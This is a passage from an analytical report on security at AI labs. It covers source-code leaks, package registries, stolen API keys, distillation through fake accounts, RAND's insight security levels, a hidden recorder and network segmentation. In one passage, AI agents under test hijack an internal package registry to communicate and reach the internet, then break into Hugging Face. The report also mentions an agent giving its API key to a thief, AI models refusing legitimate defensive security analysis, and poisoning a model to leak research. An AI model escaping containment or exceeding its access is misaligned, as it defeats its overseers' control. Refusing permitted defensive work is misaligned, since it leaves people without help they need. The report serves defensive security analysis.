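Anthropic's description is plausible, since a website tool doesn't need to hold weights or customers' conversations. But the drafts gave rivals early news of a model that Anthropic considered a "step change". They also contained the names Mythos and Capybara, so anyone who followed the news knew what Anthropic called the model weeks before the April reports that outsiders had used it. This further weakens Halborn's theory that the outsiders needed naming conventions stolen from Mercor, although programs may have used a different name to request the model.

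On 31 March, the same day as the attack on the Axios library, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The leak comprised around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) describes the code as part of an upload to npm. *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), from the news site Axios, reports more specifically that a routine update included an internal debugging file, which pointed to an archive of the full code on Anthropic's cloud storage. If so, Anthropic made two errors, publishing the debugging file and not requiring a login for the archive. A login requirement would have made the published file much less harmful.

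The code was for the harness, the software that gives the model instructions and lets it use other tools, and did not include the model's weights. A competitor could study the harness to improve its own coding agent. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, also told Nolan that the code might reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work, which could help a sophisticated attacker get around its safeguards.

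Anthropic called the leak a "release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said that it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. The distinction is fair because nobody broke in, but a competitor who reads the code learns as much as if a hacker had stolen it. Paz thought that someone had probably bypassed the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards were in place and failed to stop the leak. An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source code in February 2025.

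OpenAI could make its stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but Anthropic couldn't undo its leak, because people had copied the code across GitHub within hours. A lab therefore has to catch this kind of mistake before publication. Its build system can list the files in each finished package and stop the release if an unexpected one appears. This check would probably have caught Anthropic's debugging file. Unless the attacker also controlled the check, it might have caught the harmful TanStack versions too, because each contained a large extra file that wasn't in the package's declared contents.

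Making website files private by default would have been enough to prevent the exposure. If an employee forgot to make a picture public, it would be missing from the web page and somebody would soon complain. When files are public by default, an employee who forgets to make a draft private exposes it and may never find out.

### The package registry at the edge of the research network

A lab can run its own package registry, which fetches packages from public registries and supplies them to internal machines. The lab can then apply a waiting period at the registry instead of relying on every laptop's settings. OpenAI had such a registry in its research network, using JFrog's Artifactory software.

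OpenAI explained why it used an internal package registry in a technical report in August 2026. AI agents in training and testing needed to install packages, and the company did not want their containers to contact public registries directly. An internal registry was also more reliable. The registry still needed its own internet connection, which OpenAI intended only for fetching packages. Research jobs that needed web pages had a separate, centrally controlled service.

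In 2026, agents being tested misused the registry to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that many of the environments involved were not supposed to have internet access.

Containers without an internet connection are not isolated if they can all reach a server that has one. The registry was therefore part of the core's boundary, and OpenAI needed to protect it as carefully as the controls that blocked outside connections. A lab might overlook this because a registry mostly holds copies of packages that anyone can download elsewhere, and researchers tend to think about it only when it stops working.

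On 27 June, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity around the registry, but they decided the test could continue. A week later, the registry failed under the agents' heavy use, and the security team found that the agents had taken control of it. The team repaired the registry, and tests resumed within days. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not yet understood what the episode meant for containment.

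It was still reasonable to build the registry, because without one OpenAI would have had to let each container contact public sites or stop agents from installing new packages. A lab that wants a registry without a live internet connection can download packages on a separate machine, check them there and copy the approved ones across, much as the SL5 draft requires for incoming data. Someone would have to check and copy each new version, and researchers would have to wait for any package the registry didn't yet have.

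## Customer accounts, payments and API keys

Almost anyone with an email address and a bank card can open a customer account, whereas a lab can choose which machines may use its package registry. The account holds the customer's billing details and lets its user send requests to the serving fleet, so a thief may want it for the data or for access to the model.

### Where a card number goes

Online companies usually arrange payments so that they never handle a full card number. Suppose a customer subscribes to a lab's chatbot for $20 a month:

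1. The lab's payment page displays a form that comes from a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for other businesses.
2. The customer types her card number into the form, and her browser sends it straight to the processor.
3. The processor asks her bank to approve the payment.
4. The processor stores the card number and gives the lab a payment token, a random reference that stands for the card. It also tells the lab the card type, the last four digits and the expiry date.
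5. The lab saves these with its billing records and uses the payment token to request next month's $20.

A payment token normally works only for payments to one lab, so a thief can't use it in a shop. It is unrelated to the login tokens used in single sign-on.

Card companies require businesses to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers every system that stores, processes or transmits card data or could affect its security. Among other things, businesses must encrypt stored card numbers, restrict who can see them and test their defences. They may not keep the card's security code after the bank has approved the payment. A lab that lets a payment processor handle card numbers has far fewer systems to bring up to this standard. It still has to protect the payment page, because an intruder who can alter it could replace the processor's form with a fake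 one and collect customers' card numbers.

A thief who copies a lab's billing records gets names, email and postal addresses, subscription plans, spending and partial card details. These are enough to forge a convincing invoice but not to make a purchase. If the thief also steals the lab's login to its payment processor, they may be able to issue charges or refunds in the lab's name.

### The ChatGPT billing fault of March 2023

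On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT subscribers could see other subscribers' billing details, although nobody had attacked OpenAI. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the problem to a flaw in redis-py, a free code library.

OpenAI kept copies of user information in a cache so that its servers didn't have to query the main database for every request. The servers shared a pool of connections to this cache. Normally a server sent a request over a connection, collected the reply and returned the connection to the pool. If the server cancelled the request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and caused an error. When it matched the type the new request expected, the website treated it as the next user's own information.

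At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a change to its server that caused a surge in cancelled requests. For the next nine hours, subscribers who opened their subscription management page might see another person's name, email address and payment address, along with the type, last four digits and expiry date of that person's card. Some confirmation emails also went to the wrong people. OpenAI estimated that the fault might have exposed the details of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period, but believed that other people had seen the details of very few subscribers. Some users could also see the titles of other people's chats.

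The fault exposed no full card numbers. But PCI DSS does little to prevent this kind of mistake, which occurred in the ordinary software that shows customers their accounts. OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to fix it and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The check is more useful than the library fix because it should also catch mix-ups with other causes.

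### Stolen API keys

Customers who build their own programs on a lab's models use an API key, a long secret string that the program sends with every request. The lab charges the customer's account for every request that includes the key. It can't also require a hardware security key, because the program runs without a person present to touch one.

Programmers have often left API keys in code they published. In 2023 the security firm GitGuardian counted more than 50,000 OpenAI keys exposed on GitHub, according to Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4*. One person who searched another code-sharing site, Replit, boasted of finding over 1,000 working keys.

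Thieves have since found other ways to get keys. In March 2026 someone stole one from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and used it for three weeks. As METR (2026) recounts, a researcher had put a control panel for AI agents on a personal cloud server. An AI model had written most of the panel's code, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login. The thief probably found the panel by looking through lists of newly registered web addresses, then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent provided it.

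The thief used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR didn't notice because it regularly runs very large tests and was used to seeing odd error messages about usage limits. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill, and at that time METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

A small company with a stolen key finds out sooner, but may have to pay for the thief's usage. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia describes a team of three developers in Mexico whose bill reached $82,000 in two days after someone misused their Google key. The developers said Google had not offered to reduce it. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* describes a larger case, handled by security researchers at Unit 42, in which a thief's traffic cost the victim nearly $1 million.

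Most thieves probably can't use that much computing, so they resell it. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes how sellers put many stolen keys behind a proxy, a server that passes on customers' requests and hides who sent them. Some buyers want to avoid paying full price, and others live in countries where the lab doesn't offer its service. The proxy spreads their requests across the keys. If it handles $5,000 of use a day through 100 keys, each victim loses only $50 a day, which a busy company might mistake for normal growth. The security firm Sysdig found one proxy with 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone.

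### The OpenCode breach

A thief who breaks into a service that stores API keys for many customers can collect them all at once. OpenCode is a free coding agent that works with models from several labs. Its makers also run OpenCode Console, an online service where a team can store its keys. Team members can use the models without seeing the keys, which protects the keys from careless employees but puts them all on OpenCode's servers.

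On 17 October 2026, OpenCode announced that an intruder had got into Console the night before. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reports that the intruder entered an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The breach affected 1.4 per cent of Console's users. OpenCode has not said how many people that is, and the number can't be calculated from the 13 million monthly users the company claims for OpenCode as a whole, because Console is a separate service.

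Several customers learned of the theft from their bills before OpenCode announced it. One reported charges of $281 from OpenAI and $168 from Anthropic, and another said he lost $1,700, according to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026). Anthropic revoked the keys it thought the thieves had, and Google suspended projects that showed signs of misuse. OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and refund the credits.

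Customers also had to act themselves, because deleting a key from Console doesn't disable it at the lab that issued it. A thief with a copy can keep using it, as Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées* points out. Even revoking a key may not take effect at once. The security firm Aikido found that deleted Google keys kept working for up to 23 minutes, according to The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads*. At the rate at which the Mexican team lost money, 23 minutes would cost about $650, far less than the team lost in the two days before anyone stopped the thief.

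OpenCode called the incident part of a large-scale distillation attack, meaning that someone wanted the models' answers to train another model, but gave no evidence for this. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who objected to calling the theft of API keys "distillation" and found it unclear how such a high volume of requests related to training. His doubts are reasonable, since a proxy that resells access would produce much the same charges. Knowing who was buying the access could help a lab prevent another theft.

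### Fake accounts and distillation

Labs routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and most other leading labs forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to American senators and officials, described in Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. All the figures in the table are Anthropic's.

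| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was trying to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents |

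Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the first three companies got access through commercial proxy services that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests for training data with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

Each account's activity may be unremarkable. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, the Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June. Spread evenly over 25,000 accounts, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which a programmer could easily send in a morning.

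Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts. It found tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers there. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

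This is fairly specific evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the records, so outsiders can't check it. Nor did Anthropic explain in its February post how it separated training requests from those of the proxies' other customers. Anthropic also had a policy to defend, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China. It argued that Chinese companies' rapid progress depended in significant part on copying and so did not prove the limits useless. The 150,000 exchanges it attributes to DeepSeek, less than 1 per cent of the February total, look like a small contribution to a leading model. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made its own accusation against DeepSeek earlier that month, in a memo to a committee of the House of Representatives.

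None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba declined to comment on the June letter. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its main model, and the Chinese government insisted that the country's AI companies had made their progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers outside government also doubted the accusation, citing a lack of evidence and, in some cases, the model's own technical innovations.

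In September, after several American agencies issued a joint warning, China's commerce ministry called the distillation claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That description is correct, but the ministry's reported remarks don't address Anthropic's complaint, which was about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

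### What a customer can take through the API

A rival can train its weaker model on a stronger model's answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers, as Anthropic thinks DeepSeek did with some of its requests, or to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

The reasoning a model writes out before its answer is especially useful for training, and labs often hide some of it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. The result may differ from the reasoning Claude would have used, but a rival can still train on it. Anthropic counted the exchanges but did not measure how much they improved anyone's model.

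The weights are much harder to get this way, because the API returns only text and sometimes scores. But a customer can work out one part of the weights from the scores. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *d* numbers by a table of weights with one row for each word it knows, which gives every word a score for how well it would fit next. If an attacker collects the full list of scores for many different prompts, they can build every list by adding together multiples of just *d* of them. This lets the attacker find *d*, the model's width, and reconstruct the table, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

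In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 each. In a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a width of 8,000, the last layer would contain 800 million weights, or 0.08 per cent of the total. The remaining weights lie behind many steps that don't reduce to simple multiplication, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to recover them from a large commercial model. Labs can block the method by not revealing the model's full scores.

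Unlike someone with only customer access, an intruder inside the serving fleet could send out the weights themselves, and egress limits are meant to slow that down. These limits do nothing against distillation, because it uses the answers that the lab sells to its customers.

### Defences and their costs for honest customers

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. It would slow a thief with one stolen key, but the accounts in the Alibaba case could have stayed under any limit that a working programmer would accept. A spending cap is more useful to the key's owner. If the Mexican team had been able to set a firm limit of $500 a month, it would have lost less than 1 per cent of what it did. But a cap also cuts off a company whose app suddenly becomes popular, so some customers will prefer an alert. METR has added spending alerts to its keys where possible since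 it was the victim of a theft.

Labs and code-sharing sites can also scan public code for strings that look like API keys and cancel those that work. This would have caught many of the keys that GitGuardian counted, but it can't find a key that a thief has taken from OpenCode's servers or tricked an agent into revealing. Cancelling a key without warning also stops the owner's program. Most labs would rather do that than let a thief run up a bill, though a company that supplies software to hospitals might prefer the risk of a bill to an outage.

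To find networks of fake accounts, a lab has to link them by payment cards, internet addresses, timing and the wording of prompts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also share information about suspected distillation, according to Eastland. But honest customers can look connected too. Three hundred students may use the same university network to send nearly identical prompts the night before a deadline, and a company may pay for 50 accounts with one card.

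Even a good detector will flag many honest customers if fraud is rare. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent ones but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and nearly 50,000 honest ones, so about 69 per cent of the flagged accounts will be honest. If the lab automatically bans every flagged account, it will lose customers and spend a great deal on appeals. It could instead slow those accounts down or ask their owners for proof of identity.

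Identity checks make each fake account more expensive. Anthropic has tightened verification in its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, because people most often exploited these to create fraudulent accounts. A determined company can still pay real people to open accounts. The checks may also shut out customers who lack the right documents.

The checks also create new data to steal. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) notes that the hackers who took OpenAI customers' details from Mixpanel, the analytics company, got no government IDs. A breach at a company that checks passports could be much worse, because people can replace a stolen API key in minutes but can't change their date of birth or face. A lab can reduce the danger by having the pictures deleted after the check and keeping only the result. It may also want to keep a coded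 version of the document number, made with a secret key, to detect when someone uses one passport for 50 accounts. But once the pictures are deleted, staff can't look again at a document that later seems suspicious.

Labs increasingly reserve strict checks for their most dangerous models, so that ordinary customers can avoid the checks. But these checks can shut out people who need access urgently. While OpenCode was investigating its breach, the AI models its staff were using refused to analyse the attackers' code because it set off their safety filters. The staff made better progress after getting access to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives verified users models less likely to refuse defensive security work, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*. A company that might need such access would do well to apply before it is attacked.

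Tiered access also makes approved accounts more attractive to thieves. The reported use of Mythos through a contractor suggests how they might get in. In May 2026, two months after METR's key was stolen, hackers targeted the organization, possibly to gain access to the most advanced models. They tried stolen passwords, probed its public services and sent its staff deceptive messages, apparently without success. METR keeps the keys for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, away from researchers who don't need them. The researcher whose server exposed the key in March had no access to those keys, so the thief could use only publicly available models.

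## Research secrets in chat, documents and meetings

A thief with access to a lab's messages, documents and meetings can learn how to build a better model than the one a stolen API key would let them query. This is the strongest reason to take the security of office systems seriously. Researchers often describe an algorithmic insight in a chat channel or design document before anyone turns it into code.

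In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a RAND study on how to protect such insights, which they sort by when a lab uses them. Some, such as a better architecture or a new way to clean data, improve a model before or during training. Others improve a trained model at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the lab trains it towards the ones they prefer. The rest make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use.

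Together these techniques are worth a great deal. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, a developer with up-to-date techniques could match a model trained with $80 million of computing by spending $40 million eight months later, or $10 million two years later.

### Why a lab can't lock insights away

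A lab can keep its weights on a few servers, and RAND's benchmark for weights bans copies on laptops from SL2 upwards. A training recipe, the techniques and settings a lab uses to train a model, is much harder to confine. It exists in code, internal documents and its developers' memories, so a thief who can't get the code can still steal a document or get a developer to talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating insights completely is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

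Some insights are easier to guard than others. A custom training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model, whereas rivals could learn the idea of a reasoning model from the products. But an insight's value has little to do with how easy it is to protect. The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models, yet its central idea is simple enough that somebody could have given it away in a phone call.

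| | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes for a leading model | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| People who need them | Few need the files, since others can use the model through an interface | Often whole research teams and the engineers who apply their work |
| Location | Known servers | Code, documents, messages, screens and people's memories |
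| Loss of value | As better models appear | After weeks or years, when rivals find the same idea or a better one |
| What a thief needs to use them | Machines to run the model | Chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them |

These differences make some of the best protections for weights nearly useless for protecting insights. Even a 100-kilobyte document, about 16,000 words, passes through a 10 Mbit/s egress limit in 0.08 seconds, and a thief who photographs it on a screen doesn't use the lab's network.

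### Forty-four ways to steal an insight

RAND's earlier study listed 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights. Its new study lists 44 ways to get at insights, grouped into the same nine categories.

| Category | Methods for weights (2024) | Methods for insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising existing logins | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
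| Going round the main defences | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific methods | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |

RAND regrouped some of the older methods, so the changes within a category are only approximate. Still, most of the growth is in methods that rely on watching, listening and talking. A camera pointed at a whiteboard can capture the idea written on it, though not a terabyte of weights.

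Six methods are new. A spy may draw an employee into a friendly technical conversation, read a screen over someone's shoulder, watch or listen from outside the building, or hide a recorder inside it. A former employee may pass on what they remember, perhaps without realising it is secret. The most elaborate method is to poison a model's training data so that the model later copies insights to a less secure place.

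The experts RAND consulted thought that even amateurs (OC1) could use exposed passwords, exploit incorrect settings, deceive staff and learn secrets from former employees. Such attacks require little skill because they rely mainly on mistakes by people at the lab. The experts worried most about intelligence gathered from people, including researchers who say too much at conferences and parties.

RAND also cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which friendly hackers tried to get sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. An AI lab may be more careful than the average company was ten years ago, but its researchers also work in cafés, at home and at conferences.

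AI tools can also expose research secrets. A coding assistant that can search all of a lab's code may show an employee work that she isn't allowed to open herself. If meetings are transcribed automatically, an intruder who gains access to the transcripts can search a year of meetings for the name of a project, without having to be within earshot when it was discussed.

### Five levels of protection

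RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, designed to counter the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for model weights. A lab must first protect its weights to a suitable level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. The lab then adds the measures for insights, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information into compartments that only listed people may open. An intruder who gets into one compartment learns nothing about the others. RAND illustrates this with Dr Chen, a fictional researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how that data affects another team's secret training recipe. At a lab with no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads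 it to her laptop.

| Level | Some of the measures it adds | What happens when Dr Chen asks |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models kept off the public internet; intruder detection on laptops and networks | She opens the recipe herself, as any employee could |
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing; encrypted disks; central control of phones and laptops; exit procedures for leavers | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary |
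| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codenames; no personal devices or USB drives; limits on copying and screenshots; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | She gets a summary without the techniques, through a channel that logs the transfer and raises an alert |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; soundproof rooms; travel rules; searches at the exit | Two people approve the summary, and a hidden mark identifies her copy |
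| ISL5 | Separate, shielded buildings; government-style clearance; no remote work; possibly living quarters on site | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary arrives on a drive under a two-person rule |

One ISL4 measure is the canary trap, in which the lab gives people slightly different versions of a secret document and watches for any of them to appear elsewhere. This works well for a strategy paper, but with a training recipe the lab has to choose a change that won't ruin a colleague's experiment.

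The step from ISL1 to ISL2 probably gives the most protection for its cost. Suppose each employee's account has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a break-in during the year. If all 3,000 employees of a lab can open the recipe, an intruder is practically certain to get into at least one account with access. The chance falls to 26 per cent if 60 people have access and to 4 per cent if eight do.

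It is less clear how many labs have taken that step. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues guess that most leading developers may already have the lower levels' measures, and think labs can probably begin on ISL3 now. But they label the ISL1 version of Dr Chen's story "Current Best Practice", and say that even informal need-to-know sharing departs from the open culture of many organisations. Most likely, many labs have ISL2's encryption and device management but still let too many employees read one another's research, though RAND did not inspect any labs to confirm this.

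The study rests on the judgement of 20 experts, mostly from a workshop in May 2025. They agreed on the first two levels and on the danger from insiders. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the people who would have to work under these rules had little say in them.

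### What intruders have reached

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. This forum was separate from the public one that Hacktron broke into in 2026. The New York Times made the intrusion public in 2024. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, which summarises the Times report, the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technologies but apparently no training data, algorithms, results or customer data. OpenAI had not confirmed the breach when ITPro's article was written.

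The distinction between designs and algorithms is less reassuring than it seems, because a colleague's explanation of how a system works may contain the insight even if it includes no code. Outsiders haven't seen the messages, so they can't tell whether the hacker learned anything that a rival could use.

OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach in April 2023. It did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without ties to a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at the company, worried that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. His worry was reasonable, because a forum that one person can break into won't keep out an intelligence service. OpenAI's reasoning also suggests why there is so little public information about such breaches. Data breach laws mostly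 protect personal information, so a lab that loses only research ideas may have no duty to disclose the loss.

In the most recent case, on about 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

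On 9 October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room at the company. He is a Saudi citizen who had worked there since July 2025. The criminal complaint alleges that security cameras showed him near the room on several dates and that he had no authority to attend meetings there. Those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Officials described the case as a matter of national security, but he is charged with intercepting speech, not espionage or theft of trade secrets. Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) notes that it was not immediately clear what the device had recorded, if anything.

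A hidden recorder is well suited to stealing insights, whoever planted it. Compressed speech takes about 7 megabytes an hour, so a four-gigabyte drive can hold more than 500 hours of meetings. A simple recorder never connects to the lab's network, so egress limits and login monitoring can't detect it. If it doesn't transmit, the radio sensors that RAND recommends at ISL4 won't find it either. The lab then has to search the room or catch the device on the person who comes back to collect it.

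RAND had added hidden recorders to its list of methods less than three months earlier. One of its examples was a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow in 1945. The Americans did not find the listening device inside it until 1952, while OpenAI took about two days to find the recorder.

The evidence about Slack is weaker. Anthropic has not confirmed that Cathedral found a path to its Slack messages. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that joining the race towards self-improving AI was an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from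 a private company's Slack. He was objecting to a company making that decision alone, not to Slack's security, but the remark fits the former OpenAI employee's description of a company that ran on Slack.

### Whether the secrets are worth protecting

Many insights spread without any theft. Researchers published the transformer and the core techniques of RLHF, so anyone could use them. Other insights travel with the people who know them. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he had been at Anthropic for only four months when he left. Nothing suggests that he passed on anything confidential, but researchers keep what they have learned when they change employers. Even if a lab spends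 heavily on guarding an idea, a rival may hire one of its inventors a month later.

Theft still gives a rival things that hiring doesn't. A new employee remembers their own projects, but a copy of a research channel also records what their colleagues tried and why it failed. Participants in RAND's workshop counted knowing what doesn't work as part of an insight, and that knowledge could save a rival months of experiments. Theft also helps organisations that leading researchers would refuse to join. It also takes away the lab's choice of when to publish a technique, which it might otherwise do after using it for a year.

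Harm to research is a more serious objection. Dr Chen has to decide which data to collect using a summary by someone who doesn't do her job, and she may never learn of an important detail it omits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields, and that ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a lab operates. At ISL5, only people with one country's security clearance could see certain insights. Coxon is British, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, so an American clearance rule might have kept him out of the most sensitive work at both companies.

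Compartments could hurt safety research in particular, because someone who tests whether a model conceals what it is doing may need to know exactly how the lab trained it. They could also hide careless work from colleagues who would have objected. A lab can give its safety staff access to several compartments, but their accounts then become especially valuable to a thief, and ISL5 forbids such access for the most sensitive compartments. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers at ISL2, but this doesn't help staff if a compartment has kept them from seeing the problem.

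These drawbacks weigh heavily against the top two levels. They hardly matter at ISL2, where Dr Chen loses perhaps a day while her manager asks for a summary. RAND thinks ISL3 would slow work noticeably, but compares it to what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

Nobody has shown publicly what a stolen insight was worth to the thief, and RAND's study did not try to estimate it. The study gives the example of DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing, at least partly because of better techniques. That shows how much techniques can matter to a company short of chips, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek stole any. The comparison may also overstate DeepSeek's efficiency, because the $5.6 million the company reported for its final training run left out earlier research, and analysts put its total hardware spending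 at well over $500 million.

The value of a theft depends largely on how soon the thief would have found the idea anyway. Suppose a company that spends $1 billion a year on training steals a technique that cuts this cost by 30 per cent. The theft saves it about $150 million if it would have found the technique itself six months later, but only $25 million if it would have taken one month. Even the smaller figure would justify moving a training recipe out of a channel that dozens of people can read, which costs almost nothing, but it would not obviously justify shielded buildings and a ban on remote work.

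## Keeping a breach of business systems away from model weights

Some research ideas will end up in a lab's office software, but the lab can try to stop anyone from getting from that software to the model weights. The method is segmentation, which means dividing systems so that access to one gives no access to the next. The division is never complete, because researchers have to send code, data and instructions every day to the core systems that hold the weights, and an attacker can try to use the same routes.

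### Walls, zero trust and tiers

Companies have traditionally defended a network at its perimeter. A firewall blocks most connections from outside, employees connect through a few controlled entry points, and the computers inside accept one another's requests with few further checks. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the American standards agency NIST, gives two reasons why this isn't enough. An intruder who gets past the perimeter can move freely inside it, and a company with cloud services, remote staff and several internal networks no longer has a single perimeter to defend.

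Designers of a zero trust network assume that an attacker is already inside it. Before each session, an access system checks both the person and the device, and grants only the access they need. Being inside the network or using a company-owned device is not enough to get access.

Suppose a researcher at her desk in the office wants to open the results of an experiment. If the lab only guards the edge of its network, it might be enough that her computer is in the building. Under zero trust, the access system checks who she is, whether her laptop is up to date and whether she works on that project. It would make the same checks if she were in a hotel. An intruder on the receptionist's computer would fail them, despite being on the office network.

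Zero trust protects less against an intruder who takes over the researcher's laptop after she has passed the checks. It also makes the access system a more attractive target. Rose and colleagues wrote for civilian, unclassified systems and expected most organisations to combine zero trust with walls. That combination suits a lab because a wall stops most attackers from sending any request to the machines that hold the weights, and zero trust limits what those who get past it can do.

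Tiered administration deals with the narrower problem of protecting accounts that can change other systems. Microsoft's original version, for Windows networks, has three tiers. Tier 0 contains the servers that check everyone's logins, tier 1 the application servers and their data, and tier 2 the staff's computers. A tier 0 administrator never logs in to a machine in a lower tier, because whoever controls that machine could steal the administrator's credentials. Accounts and machines in a lower tier never manage a higher one. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* also tells administrators not to do administrative work on computers they use for email and browsing. A network boundary wouldn't enforce these rules, since all three tiers may be inside it.

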